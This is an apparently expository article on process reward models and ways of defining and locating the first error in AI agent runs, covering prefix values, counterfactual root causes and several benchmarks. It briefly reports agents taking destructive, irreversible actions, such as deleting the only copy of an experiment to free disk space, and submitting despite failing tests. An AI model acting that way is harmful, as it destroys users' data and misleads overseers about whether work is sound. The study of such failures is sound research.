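# Process reward models for finding the first error in an AI agent's run

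## Agent runs, retries and the models that score them

A process reward model is a machine-learning model that scores multi-step work one step at a time. An outcome reward model is simpler and gives one score to the finished work. Researchers built process reward models in 2022 and 2023 to check each step of language models' solutions to mathematics problems. They have since applied them to AI agents, in which a language model carries out a task by issuing a command, reading the result and issuing the next command, often for dozens of steps. An agent's run can fail because of an early mistake. If a process reward model can find that step, the agent can retry from there and keep the good work that came before.

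### A run, step by step

An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called the scaffold or harness. The model writes text. The scaffold picks out the command in that text, executes it in an environment such as a code repository or a terminal, and adds the output to what the model reads next. One pass through this loop is a *step*, which contains a *thought* (the model's written reasoning), an *action* (the command) and an *observation* (what the environment returned). *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this pattern and distinguished thoughts, which change only the text the model reads next, from actions, which can change the world outside that text. This distinction still matters for finding errors.

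The whole ordered record of an attempt is a *run* (many papers write *trajectory*), and the part from the start up to a given step is a *prefix*. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, write the prefix after t steps as

hₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ),

where x is the task, a is what the agent did at a step and o is what came back. A *step budget* B caps the length, at 100 steps in their study. The run ends when the agent submits its work or the budget runs out, and an evaluator then returns pass or fail. For coding tasks the evaluator is usually a set of tests that the agent cannot see.

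Because the model samples its words at random, the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Shen and colleagues ran one agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. It passed all eight times on 77 tasks and failed all eight times on 28. The results varied on the other 45, and retrying with the same agent is most useful on tasks like those.

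In an invented example, an agent receives a bug report that a calendar application displays some events on the wrong day. At step 1 the agent lists the files. At step 2 it searches them for date handling and finds a parser, which turns text into dates, and a formatter, which turns dates back into text. At step 3 it opens the formatter and writes in its thought that the formatter drops the time zone. The parser is actually what drops it, and the agent has not opened the parser. Steps 4 to 20 are decent engineering. The agent edits the formatter, writes a script that gives the formatter a date with a time zone attached, gets the right day back, tidies up and submits. The hidden tests fail because they start from text, which has to go through the parser.

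A reader who checked steps 4 to 20 one at a time would find little wrong with them. The script at the end tests only the theory the agent adopted at step 3, so its success gives no sign that the theory is wrong. The first evidence against the theory comes after the run ends, as a single binary result.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake, meaning the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. In 84.1% of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the annotators considered the final step correct. Agents were also much more likely to make a mistake right after a wrong step. In coding, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were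 5.3% and 58.1%.

How long a mistake stays hidden depends heavily on what the environment gives back. In the same data, the coding agents' own reasoning overlooked the error in 76% of cases, yet those agents solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed what the reasoning had missed. Computer-use agents usually did notice that something was wrong and solved only 19%. (Language models, not people, judged whether an agent had noticed, so the 76% is softer than the success rates.)

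### Continue, restart or go back

Someone watching a run that may be failing has three options, each requiring different knowledge: let it continue, restart the task from the beginning, or backtrack, which means restoring the state before a chosen step and letting the agent continue from there.

Justifying a decision to continue a run, rather than just continuing by default, requires some estimate of whether it will succeed. Shen and colleagues define the *prefix value*, V(hₜ), as the probability that this agent succeeds if it continues from the prefix hₜ with its remaining B − t steps. This probability can't be read off the transcript, so it has to be estimated by re-running the agent from that point many times and counting successes, or by training a model to predict the result.

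Deciding whether to restart requires judging the run as a whole, and doing so early enough to leave steps for another attempt. Shen and colleagues define a *restart value*, R(x, b), as the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds within b steps. Restarting is better when R(x, B − t) exceeds V(hₜ). Their runs had a median length of 58 steps, so a restart at step 60 of 100 leaves fewer steps than most runs used. They estimate R from earlier runs on the same task, which a user with a new task does not have.

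A restart also discards whatever the failed attempt got right. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep some of that work without identifying which step went wrong. A small monitor model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the issue and the last eight steps, and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The controller then restarts the same agent with the old code edits available as an optional patch, which is off by default. It leaves out the old conversation because continuing it may preserve the reasoning that led the run astray. With the alarm set to interrupt about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, one model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 66.6% without restarts, 66.8% with plain restarts and 71.8% with restarts that offered the old edits. This result covers only one model at one alarm setting, but it suggests that the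 saved edits helped more than the second attempt itself.

Backtracking requires knowing the step where the first error occurred and restoring the environment as it stood just before that step. Deleting the later part of the conversation is easy, but files, installed packages and running processes have to be restored too. To do this, Shen and colleagues re-ran every recorded command in a fresh container and compared each output and the set of changed files with the record. The replay matched the record for 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that differ from one execution to the next. A system that saves snapshots during the run can avoid much of this mismatch.

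Whether backtracking beats restarting depends on how much work the kept steps save. In the calendar example, the faulty step is the third, so backtracking saves only two quick steps and restarting would do nearly as well. If the agent had first spent forty steps getting the project to build, the same mistake would come at step 43, and knowing its location would save the agent from redoing that work. If the discarded steps still count against the budget, the agent returns to a good position with less of the budget left than it had the first time.

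Restarting a run requires knowing only that something went wrong, while backtracking also requires knowing at which step. Researchers call the first ability *detection* and the second *localization*.

### Models that score a run, models that score its steps

A reward model takes a task and an attempt and returns a number for how good the attempt is. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where that number serves as the training signal, but the same model can pick the best of several attempts, and many papers then call it a verifier. The two kinds differ in what they take in and give out. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision (2024)* has compact definitions, which carry over to a run on task x with steps s₁ to sₙ:

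- outcome reward model: p = ORM(x, s₁…sₙ), the probability that the final result is correct;
- process reward model: pₜ = PRM(x, s₁…sₜ₋₁, sₜ), a score for step t given everything before it.

An outcome model returns one score for the whole run, while a process model returns one for each of the run's n steps, so only a process model can identify a step. Suppose an outcome model scores the calendar run at 0.1. The score would be 0.1 whether the trouble began at step 3 or step 19, and even a perfect outcome model would return 0 in both cases. A process model that scored steps 1 and 2 high and step 3 low would point to the formatter. What a low step score means depends on the labels used to train the model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) separates labels for whether the step itself is correct from labels for the chance that the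 attempt ends well after it.

Some reward models output only a number, while others write a critique first and derive the score from it. Scout, the 4-billion-parameter verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained, writes a critique that ends with a verdict on every step. A *judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess a run, with no special training for the job. Depending on the prompt, it can grade the run as pass or fail or give the number of the first wrong step.

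### Step supervision began in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that had to be undone to reach a correct solution. Steps before the mark counted as "correct", and the marked step and all later ones counted as "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions, about six per solution.

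Their motive was partly safety, since a model that learns only from final answers can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Without a reward model, training on final answers and training on human-written solutions gave similar rates of wrong answers (23.5% and 22.3%). Among solutions with correct answers, though, 19.8% of the answer-trained model's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% for the model trained on human-written solutions.

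They found that a model trained only on outcomes can also work as a step scorer. Their outcome model learned to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer in order to check it. In mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, and they warned that the result might not hold in fields where this is less true. Agent runs meet that condition less well, since 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake in the data of Rahman and colleagues still solved the task.

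In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied the approach on a larger scale and to harder problems, from the competition-style MATH dataset. Their labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their process model also picked out correct solutions more often than their outcome model did.

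"Let's Verify Step by Step" labelled each solution only up to its first incorrect step. This kept the comparison with outcome feedback simple, because both methods give the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the position of the mistake in an incorrect one. It also kept labelling costs down, because without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already amounts to looking for its first mistake. The convention suits mathematics well, because the steps after a wrong line are of little interest, and a solver can easily strike them out and continue from the last correct line.

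### What agents change

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) distinguishes agent runs from mathematical derivations by their transitions, the rules by which one state leads to the next. In a written derivation, transitions are known and deterministic because the next state is the old text plus the new line. An agent acts in an environment whose responses are unknown in advance and partly random, so nobody can list an action's possible outcomes and compare them. Acting in such an environment also brings new kinds of error. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tool-using runs with human labels on every agent step, counts misread tool output, breaches of policy and repeated failing commands among the incorrect steps. One of its examples is an agent that accepts a customer's claim without looking it up. Even if the claim is true, the step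 is wrong because the agent could have checked it and did not.

Actions also have side effects, some of them permanent. An agent that has sent a mistaken email cannot unsend it by backtracking. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the disk filled up and the agent cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project then built, and the benchmark counted the run as solved. Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across the collection, 75% of which were judged irreversible. Finding such a step afterwards helps explain the damage, but a retry cannot repair it.

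Exploration makes labelling harder because an agent in an unfamiliar repository has to open files that turn out to be irrelevant and try commands that fail. Labelling all these steps as errors would penalise the agent for finding out what it needs to know, so Fan and colleagues use a neutral label for steps that are reasonable but achieve little, such as requesting a valid web address and getting an error page. PRM800K also had a neutral label, but used it mostly for doubtful cases, whereas for agents it covers ordinary, necessary work.

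A verifier that works on short solutions can also fail on long agent runs. The early ReAct experiments on question answering stopped after five or seven steps. Runs in the collection of Rahman and colleagues average 28 steps in coding, 33 in computer use and 10 in scientific data analysis, with a maximum of 200, and the coding runs of Shen and colleagues average 61. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags a correct step 2% of the time, independently at each step. Over a six-step solution without errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Over 61 steps it is about 71%. A real verifier's mistakes are not independent, so the exact figures mean little, but the chance of a false alarm clearly rises with length.

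These differences weaken the assumption that made the mathematical labels workable, which is that a careful reader can tell whether a step is right by reading it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2026)* states that the correctness of an agent's individual action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless had people read the runs and mark the step where the agent went wrong, while Shen and colleagues re-ran the agent and measured where its chances of success dropped. The two procedures may not identify the same step.

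## What counts as the first error in a run

"The first error" in a run can mean at least four things: the earliest step that a careful reader would call wrong at the time, the earliest prefix that contains any error, the step whose correction would have saved the run, or the step at which the agent's chance of success fell most. In a short mathematical solution these tend to be the same step. In an agent's run they can lie several steps apart, and an agent that goes back to the wrong one may fail again.

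### Errors that a reader marks

Rahman and colleagues released 1,423 of their labelled runs as a benchmark called Traverse. Their annotators counted a step as an error if it met three conditions:

- The agent committed to a thought or action that changes the state of the task. Passively reading a file does not count.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, leaving hindsight aside.
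- The decision sent the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The first error is the earliest step that meets all three criteria. The annotators judged the agent's thought and action but not the observation, which comes from the environment. If no step meets the criteria, the run has no first error, even if it failed.

Because of the condition about evidence, the marked step can come later than one might expect. Suppose an error message names module A, and the agent concludes that the bug is in A when it is really in B. The conclusion is false, but it isn't an error, because anyone reading the same message would have drawn it. If a test then shows that the bug isn't in A and the agent still edits A, the edit is an error. An annotator marks the edit, even though the agent has been wrong about the bug's location since it read the message.

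A step can also cause harm without being an error in this sense. In the safety audit, 54% of the 65 unsafe actions were in steps labeled "correct", presumably because an agent can delete someone's data and still solve its task.

Work on mathematical reasoning often attaches the label to the prefix instead of the step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Later steps build on the faulty one, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct on its own. They therefore define y(hₜ) = 1 if the prefix up to step t contains an error and y(hₜ) = 0 if it does not. Adding steps cannot remove an error that is already there, so

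y(hₜ₊₁) ≥ y(hₜ).

The labels of a flawed solution are, for example, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the first error is the step where they change to 1. A model that predicts y correctly at every prefix therefore also finds the first error. Under this definition, a false conclusion counts as an error regardless of the evidence for it, so the reasonable guess about module A would count.

Jia and colleagues also assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. This assumption is natural for the reasoning they mainly consider, in which the model never corrects itself, but agents' runs often violate it. Of the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 343 solved the task despite a marked mistake and 588 failed without one, so the assumption is false for 931 of them (37%).

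### The step whose correction would have saved the run

People debugging a system usually want to know why it failed, and a natural test of a suspected cause is whether fixing it changes the result. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to define the error that caused a failure. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents take turns.

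Let Z(τ) = 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t of a failed run, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones. Call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0. Several mistakes may pass the test, and Zhang and colleagues then take the earliest:

t_root = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

They call this a "decisive error", and their formula also records which agent acted. The name *root-cause step* is less ambiguous, because Shen and colleagues use "decisive step" for something else.

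The test depends on how the later steps change after a correction. Zhang and colleagues write that these steps are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which borrows the definition, also lets the rest of the run unfold correctly. Read strictly, this means the earliest mistake in a failed run always passes the test, however trivial it was. Every step before it was fine, so if it is corrected and every later step goes right, the run succeeds, provided that the task was solvable at all. The test therefore adds almost nothing, because the root-cause step is always the first mistake.

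The test is more informative if the agent itself has to continue after the correction, with its usual weaknesses. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a system that does nearly this by replacing one step, re-executing the steps that depend on it and checking whether the failure becomes a success. *DeFA* (2026) describes a version that takes less compute, in which a language model reasons about the replacement without executing it. The model also considers whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. If several steps qualify, it compares how directly each explains the failure, whereas Zhang and colleagues would take the earliest.

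The three experts who labelled Who&When also worked from a looser guideline than the formula. They read the logs, chose the one agent they held directly responsible, and then chose a step by that agent. If several agents had made mistakes, they were supposed to choose the one with the most serious mistake. If one agent makes a small mistake at step 2 that would have made the run fail, and another makes a more serious mistake at step 9, the label is step 2 under the formula but step 9 under the guideline. The experts also had to choose an agent when none had made an obvious mistake, so every failed run in Who&When has a labelled step, whereas a failed run in Traverse may have none.

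Other groups judge errors by what the agent did next instead of by an imagined correction. The annotators for *AgentRx* (2026) marked every failure in a run and then picked out the *critical* one, meaning the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, warns that "unrecoverable" means only that nobody saw the agent recover. If an agent has an even chance of recovering from a mistake, the mistake will look unrecoverable in about half of the runs where it occurs, so one failed run can't show whether recovery was possible.

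### The step where the agent's chances fell

Many continuations from the same point can reveal it, because they give an estimate of the prefix value V(hₜ) of Shen and colleagues, the agent's chance of success from hₜ with the budget it has left. Before the agent has done anything, V(h₀) equals its pass rate on the task. At the end of a failed run the value is 0. The *drop* at step t, and that step's *share* of the loss, are

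Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ) and ρₜ = Δₜ / V(h₀).

The drops add up to V(h₀) − 0 because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The shares of a failed run therefore always add up to 1. A share is negative when the agent's position improved at that step.

The *decisive step* is the step with the largest drop. The *point of no return* is the earliest step after which the value stays near zero:

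t_pnr = min { t : U(hₛ) ≤ 0.15 for all s ≥ t }.

Here U is a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the value, because the value has to be estimated from a limited number of continuations.

Shen and colleagues also call a failure a *cliff* if its largest drop is at least half the sum of all its positive drops, and an *erosion* otherwise. If the agent's initial pass rate was at most 1 in 8, they call the task doomed and do not try to identify a step, since there was hardly any value to lose.

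These quantities depend on the agent and its budget. A step that ruins the run for a weak agent may barely affect a strong one. The drop also reflects everything that happened at the step, including the environment's response. In a deterministic environment, Δₜ measures only how much worse the action was than this agent's average action from that position, which is the negative of what reinforcement learning calls the action's advantage. When responses vary, the drop includes luck, so a server timeout at a bad moment can cause the largest drop in a run where the agent made no mistake. Values also tend to fall as the budget shrinks, even without a mistake.

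### An eight-step run

In another invented example, an online shop charges slightly too much whenever a customer uses a discount code, because its tax function computes tax on the full price. An agent has ten steps to fix the fault and starts with V(h₀) = 0.60.

| Step | What the agent does | V after the step | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the script from the bug report and sees the wrong total | 0.60 | 0 | 0% |
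| 2 | Opens the discount module and finds nothing obviously wrong | 0.55 | 0.05 | 8.3% |
| 3 | Concludes that the discount function takes off too little, and looks up where the code calls it | 0.20 | 0.35 | 58.3% |
| 4 | Prints the price after the discount, which is right | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | Edits the discount function to take off more | 0.18 | 0.02 | 3.3% |
| 6 | Rewrites the discount module around the edit | 0.05 | 0.13 | 21.7% |
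| 7 | Runs the tests and sees one fail | 0 | 0.05 | 8.3% |
| 8 | Submits anyway | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The drops add up to 0.60 and the shares to 1, apart from rounding. Step 3 is the decisive step, with 58% of the loss, and the failure is abrupt. After step 3, this agent gives up its theory and succeeds in only one continuation out of five.

A reader who applies the Traverse conditions marks step 5. At step 3 the theory was a fair guess, since the bug report mentions discount codes and nothing the agent had seen contradicted it. By step 5 the agent had printed output showing that the discount was right, but it edited the function anyway. If the agent had printed that output at step 1, the reader would have marked step 3 as well.

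Jia and colleagues' prefix labels change to 1 at step 3, because the conclusion there is false. Step 3 is also the root cause under the Who&When formula, which counts wrong reasoning as a mistake regardless of the evidence available at the time. An annotator who considers step 3 a fair guess rather than a mistake would put the root cause at step 5.

The point of no return is step 6, the first step after which the value stays at or below 0.15. This answer depends on the threshold (at 0.20 it would be step 3) and on how the value is measured. Shen and colleagues certify a point of no return only if all 24 continuations fail. With a true value of 0.05, that would happen only about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴), so a real measurement would usually give step 7, where the first visible symptom, the failing test, appears.

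The right step to pick depends on what it will be used for. If the agent restarts just before step 5, its chance of success is 20% (V(h₄)). If it restarts just before step 3, its chance is 55% (V(h₂)). Both figures assume that it gets back the steps it has used since that point. The reader's label is a good answer if the question is when the agent first acted unreasonably, but it's a poor place to restart this agent. That may change if the retry comes with an explanation of what was wrong at step 5, because an agent with that hint behaves differently and V does not measure its chance of success.

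Shen and colleagues describe a run on the plotting library matplotlib in which the agent's success rate fell from 9 of 32 continuations to 0 of 32 at step 6, when it turned to the wrong class. Three of four language-model judges instead marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. The action at step 6 was a harmless file search. Across the paper's runs, 81% of the decisive steps were reads like this one. Traverse's annotators would not mark such a step as an error unless the agent's accompanying thought committed it to something.

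### Can a run with an error still succeed?

Taken literally, the Traverse condition about paths contradicts another part of the same study. If a step leaves no path that could still solve the task, the agent cannot recover. Yet Rahman and colleagues describe correctness as local and say a run may contain an error and still succeed if a later step offsets it. The 30.5% recovery rate given earlier depends on such runs.

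That figure would have to be zero on the strict reading, because a first mistake would be a point of no return for every possible agent. No annotator could establish that by reading a transcript. The annotators must have used a weaker reading at least some of the time, in which an error is a step the agent has to undo or work around before it can succeed. Uesato and colleagues used a similar rule for mathematics, counting a step as a major mistake if it had to be undone.

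The weaker reading fits the data better, because 44% of solved runs in software engineering, 23% in computer use and 4% in science contain a marked mistake. But its criterion, "had to be undone", is a matter of degree. Almost any clumsy edit needs some tidying later, and the study does not specify how much tidying makes it an error.

Rahman and colleagues worded their prompt for language-model judges differently again, requiring that the step contribute directly to a wrong outcome or prevent the task from being solved. A successful run has no wrong outcome, so a judge that follows the prompt literally should find no mistake in any of the 343 solved runs where the annotators marked one. Shen and colleagues used the same prompt and counted every mark on a successful run as a false alarm. This is consistent with the prompt, but some of those marks could be right under the annotators' rule.

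### Exploration that fails and errors that the agent repairs

Step 2 of the eight-step run is ordinary exploration. The agent opened the discount module because the bug report was about discounts, but the bug was elsewhere. The Traverse conditions handle this well because opening a file is a passive read and the choice was sensible given the evidence.

The counterfactual test handles this case badly. If step 2 is replaced with opening the tax module and the rest goes right, the run succeeds, so step 2 passes the test for a root cause. So does step 1. Only the requirement that the step was a mistake excludes them, and the formula takes that as given and leaves the judgment to the annotator. The feasibility check in *DeFA* helps only a little, because opening the tax module was feasible but the agent had no reason to do it.

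*AgentRx* defines failure very broadly, to include any point at which the agent made no progress toward a correct outcome, such as an invalid tool call. A good deal of reasonable exploration would count as failure. This matters less because the annotators then look for the earliest failure without a recovery, and an agent normally recovers from a dead end by trying something else. Prefix values need no special rule for dead ends. The value drops by however much the dead end sets the agent back, 0.05 in the example. A failed command can even raise the value, for instance when a test reproduces the bug for the first time and the agent learns where to look.

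Errors that the agent later repairs are harder to classify. Suppose an agent starts at 0.60, falls to 0.20 after a mistake at step 3, recovers to 0.55 by repairing the damage at step 5, and falls to 0 after an unrelated mistake at step 9. The drops are 0.40, −0.35 and 0.55, or 67%, −58% and 92% of the total drop. Step 9 is the decisive step and, by the *AgentRx* rule, also the critical failure. The Traverse first mistake is step 3, because it is the earliest wrong step whether or not the agent repaired it. An agent that returned to step 3 would throw away its repair and all the sound work after it.

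Prefix correctness does worst, because every prefix after step 3 keeps the label 1 even after the run recovers. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for mathematical reasoning by long-thinking models, which often notice an error and go back. It labels the steps after an error by two rules. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on the error is also incorrect. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the error or starts a new, sound approach is correct. In the run above, step 4 would be incorrect and step 5 correct.

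They also showed that the older convention does harm by leading some models to reject correct solutions over mistakes that had already been fixed. They collected solutions with correct final answers, some flawless and some containing a mistake that was later corrected, and had three published process reward models judge whether each solution was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did best, with 98% accuracy on the flawless solutions and 88% on the self-corrected ones. Accuracy fell from 93% to 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B and from 79% to 27% for MathShepherd-PRM-7B.

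The cessation rule needs some care when applied to agents. Stating the right line repairs a written solution, but an agent that writes "I was wrong about the discount function" must also revert the edit. Rahman and colleagues found that agents recovered from mistakes about as often whether or not they noticed them. They count a run as recovered only if it solves the task, because a return to correct-looking steps does not by itself rescue it. In software engineering, 76% of runs recovered in both cases. In computer use, 18% recovered when the agent had noticed and 16% when it had not. Language models judged whether the agent had noticed.

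### Failures with no single error, and failures with two

Some runs fail without a clearly wrong step. The agent may test slightly too little, read a file slightly too quickly and settle for a mediocre plan, which together cause the failure. Rahman and colleagues found no single first mistake in about 43% of failed runs, with shares of 50% in software engineering, 43% in computer use and 28% in science. They exclude these runs from their analyses of what follows a first mistake, and acknowledge that the idea of a first mistake is least clear when a failure builds up over several weak decisions.

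A run has no first error only if every step is labelled correct, so a diffuse failure, in which no single step is clearly wrong, gets the same labels as a success. Scout's training data, which covers coding and computer use, includes 1,328 runs with every step labelled correct, but the study's percentages imply that only about 1,150 runs in the whole collection solved their task, so some of the runs labelled fully correct apparently failed.

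The Who&When guideline goes to the other extreme and requires the annotator to name a step. Shares can represent a diffuse failure without singling out one step. If the value starts at 0.60 and six steps each lower it by 0.10, each step accounts for only 17% of the total drop. One can still compute a decisive step, but with estimated values, noise will determine which of the six it is. Diffuse failures seem to be common, since Shen and colleagues classed 30 of their 47 failures as erosions. A reader could still find mistakes in those 30 runs, because an agent can make an obvious mistake and lose most of its chance of success at other steps.

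A run can also contain several complete attempts. *DoVer* (2025) examines a session from Who&When in which the agents tried four times and made different errors in different attempts. The session would have succeeded if any one attempt had, so correcting the error in any of them might have been enough. The rule of taking the earliest error selects the one in the first attempt only because it came first.

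The reverse happens when a run contains two errors that would each have made it fail, which philosophers of causation call overdetermination. Suppose a fix requires changes to both the parser and the configuration file, and the agent gets the parser wrong at step 3 and the configuration wrong at step 6. Suppose also that this agent gets the parser wrong in 20% of its runs and the configuration wrong in 50%, independently, and never repairs either error. Its pass rate is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

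Whether correcting the parser step saves the run depends on how one treats the later steps. If they stay as recorded, the configuration error still makes the run fail. Correcting only the configuration also fails, so the failure has no root cause. If the later steps all go right, as in the Who&When wording, the run succeeds and step 3 is the root cause. If the agent continues by itself, it succeeds half of the time. *CausalFlow* reports validated repairs for 42.7% of failed executions. Overdetermined failures may account for some of the rest, although the system may also have missed repairs that existed.

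Under prefix values, the earlier error accounts for the whole loss. The value falls from 0.40 to 0 at step 3, so the configuration error at step 6 accounts for 0% of the loss because the value was already 0. If the agent had worked on the configuration first, that error would have accounted for 100%.

An error that the agent nearly always makes is even harder to see in the values. If the agent got the configuration wrong in 95% of its runs, its pass rate would be 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Shen and colleagues would class the task as doomed and not search for the error, while a person reading the transcript could immediately find the mistake in the configuration file.

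## What a step score predicts and how scores become a location

Locating an error from a process reward model's scores requires knowing what each score estimates and which pattern in the sequence marks the error. Most verifiers for agents are meant to choose between candidate actions or runs, so the better candidate only has to score higher. Locating an error is harder because it requires comparing the scores of different steps within one run.

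### Correctness, value and progress

A step score can estimate any of these:

- *Correctness* is the probability that the step itself is right, given what came before it.
- *Value* is the chance that the run succeeds after the step, the V(hₜ) of the previous section.
- *Progress* is the change in that chance, V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁), which is the drop Δₜ with its sign reversed.

In an invented example, a shop's nightly job loses some orders, and an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts to fix it.

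| Step | What the agent does | Correct? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the job's log | yes | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | Misspells a file name and gets an error | no | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | Opens the right file and finds that orders with the same timestamp overwrite each other | yes | 0.60 | +0.50 |
| 4 | Makes the job skip repeated timestamps, which still loses the orders | no | 0.35 | −0.25 |

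Step 1 is correct, but the value after it is low because the task is hard for this agent. Step 2 is a minor mistake that doesn't change the value. Step 4 is the serious mistake, yet the value after it is more than three times the value after step 1. The first value below 0.5 would therefore point to step 1, the first incorrect step to step 2, and the largest drop in value to step 4.

Slips like the one in step 2 are common. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381 in 1,373 steps, more than seven per run, although the benchmark labels only one critical error in each run. They called an error *persistent* only if they could point to a later step that still relied on it, so the misspelt file name would not count.

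*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents' actions have no clear-cut correctness. An agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button, so the click was poor but did almost no harm. In the other example, an agent that wants to post a comment must first leave the page to log in, which looks like a move away from the goal. These examples are good reasons to score consequences, but they don't show that correctness is undefined, since a reader can still see that the link was the wrong one. The login step is a problem for a score of how close to the goal the agent appears to be, but not for an accurate value score, because logging in doesn't lower the agent's chances of success.

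Choudhury defines a step's value score as the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end and γ is 0.99, a guaranteed success fifty steps away has a score of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The score then rises towards 1 as the end approaches, even if no step improves the agent's chances, and this rise can hide a small drop in those chances. Value also depends on the agent, so the scores become less accurate as training changes it. Choudhury therefore keeps an agent trained against such a model close to its previous version.

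### How a verifier produces a score

The simplest design adds a small output layer to a language model. The model reads the task, some history and one step, and the layer converts the model's internal representation of the last token into a number p. Developers then fit p to a label y by minimising either the squared error (p − y)² or the cross-entropy

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Both are lowest, on average, when p equals the mean label of the steps that the model cannot distinguish from one another. The meaning of the score therefore depends on how the labels are defined.

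*SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026) used this design for coding agents, with a squared-error loss. The labels came from hand-written rules that rewarded a step for executing successfully, opening relevant files, changing the target file, doing well on tests and not repeating earlier actions. Each label also included discounted rewards from later steps. At every step the agent proposed several actions and took the one with the highest score. It solved 51 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 57 for the same agent without the verifier, though it used fewer steps (12.2 on average, against 15.2). The six-task gap could be due to chance. The average step score was 0.489 in solved runs and 0.482 in unsolved ones. One bad step hardly changes an average over a dozen steps, so the scores may still have dropped at the errors. But the rules seem to have rewarded tidy behaviour more than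 behaviour that solved the task.

A language model can also give its verdict in words. In the plainest version it answers Yes or No to whether a step is correct, and the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" becomes the score. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, have the model reason first. For each step it writes an analysis and a short Python program, a separate process executes the program, and the model reads the output before it answers:

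pₜ = P(Yes | hₜ₋₁, sₜ, v₁…vₜ, f₁…fₜ),

where sₜ is the step, v is what the verifier wrote about each step so far and f is what its programs printed. Repeating this N times and averaging gives a steadier score. Scores above 0.5 count as "correct".

ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the errors in a set of mathematical solutions. Its F1 score is high only if the verifier both finds real errors and leaves sound solutions alone. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 60.0 when it answered directly, 75.2 when it reasoned first and 80.5 when it averaged eight attempts. Without the programs, the last score fell only to 79.3, so the score depended mostly on the written reasoning. The programs check calculations in a text, but an agent's files and web pages are not in the text.

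GenPRM's labels also blend the targets, because they call a step correct based on progress. Zhao and colleagues ran a model many times from before and after each step, and labeled the step correct if the success rate after it was at least 0.8 times the rate before. This rule scored 75.2, against 73.2 for the older rule, which accepted any step from which at least one continuation succeeded. Requiring that the success rate not fall at all lowered the result to 72.3, presumably because chance variation then caused many sound steps to be labeled incorrect.

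### Checklists, promise and progress

Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, break the task into subgoals before scoring anything. Their model turns an instruction to a web agent into a checklist, typically of three to five items, such as searching for a product, filtering the results and adding one to the basket. The items are deliberately coarse, so that an agent may apply two filters in either order. At each step the model writes feedback and then judges every item as "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". With L items, the score is

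pₜ = (1/L) Σₗ [Pₗ(Yes) + 0.5 · Pₗ(In Progress)].

If two of four items are certainly done, one is certainly in progress and one is untouched, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625.

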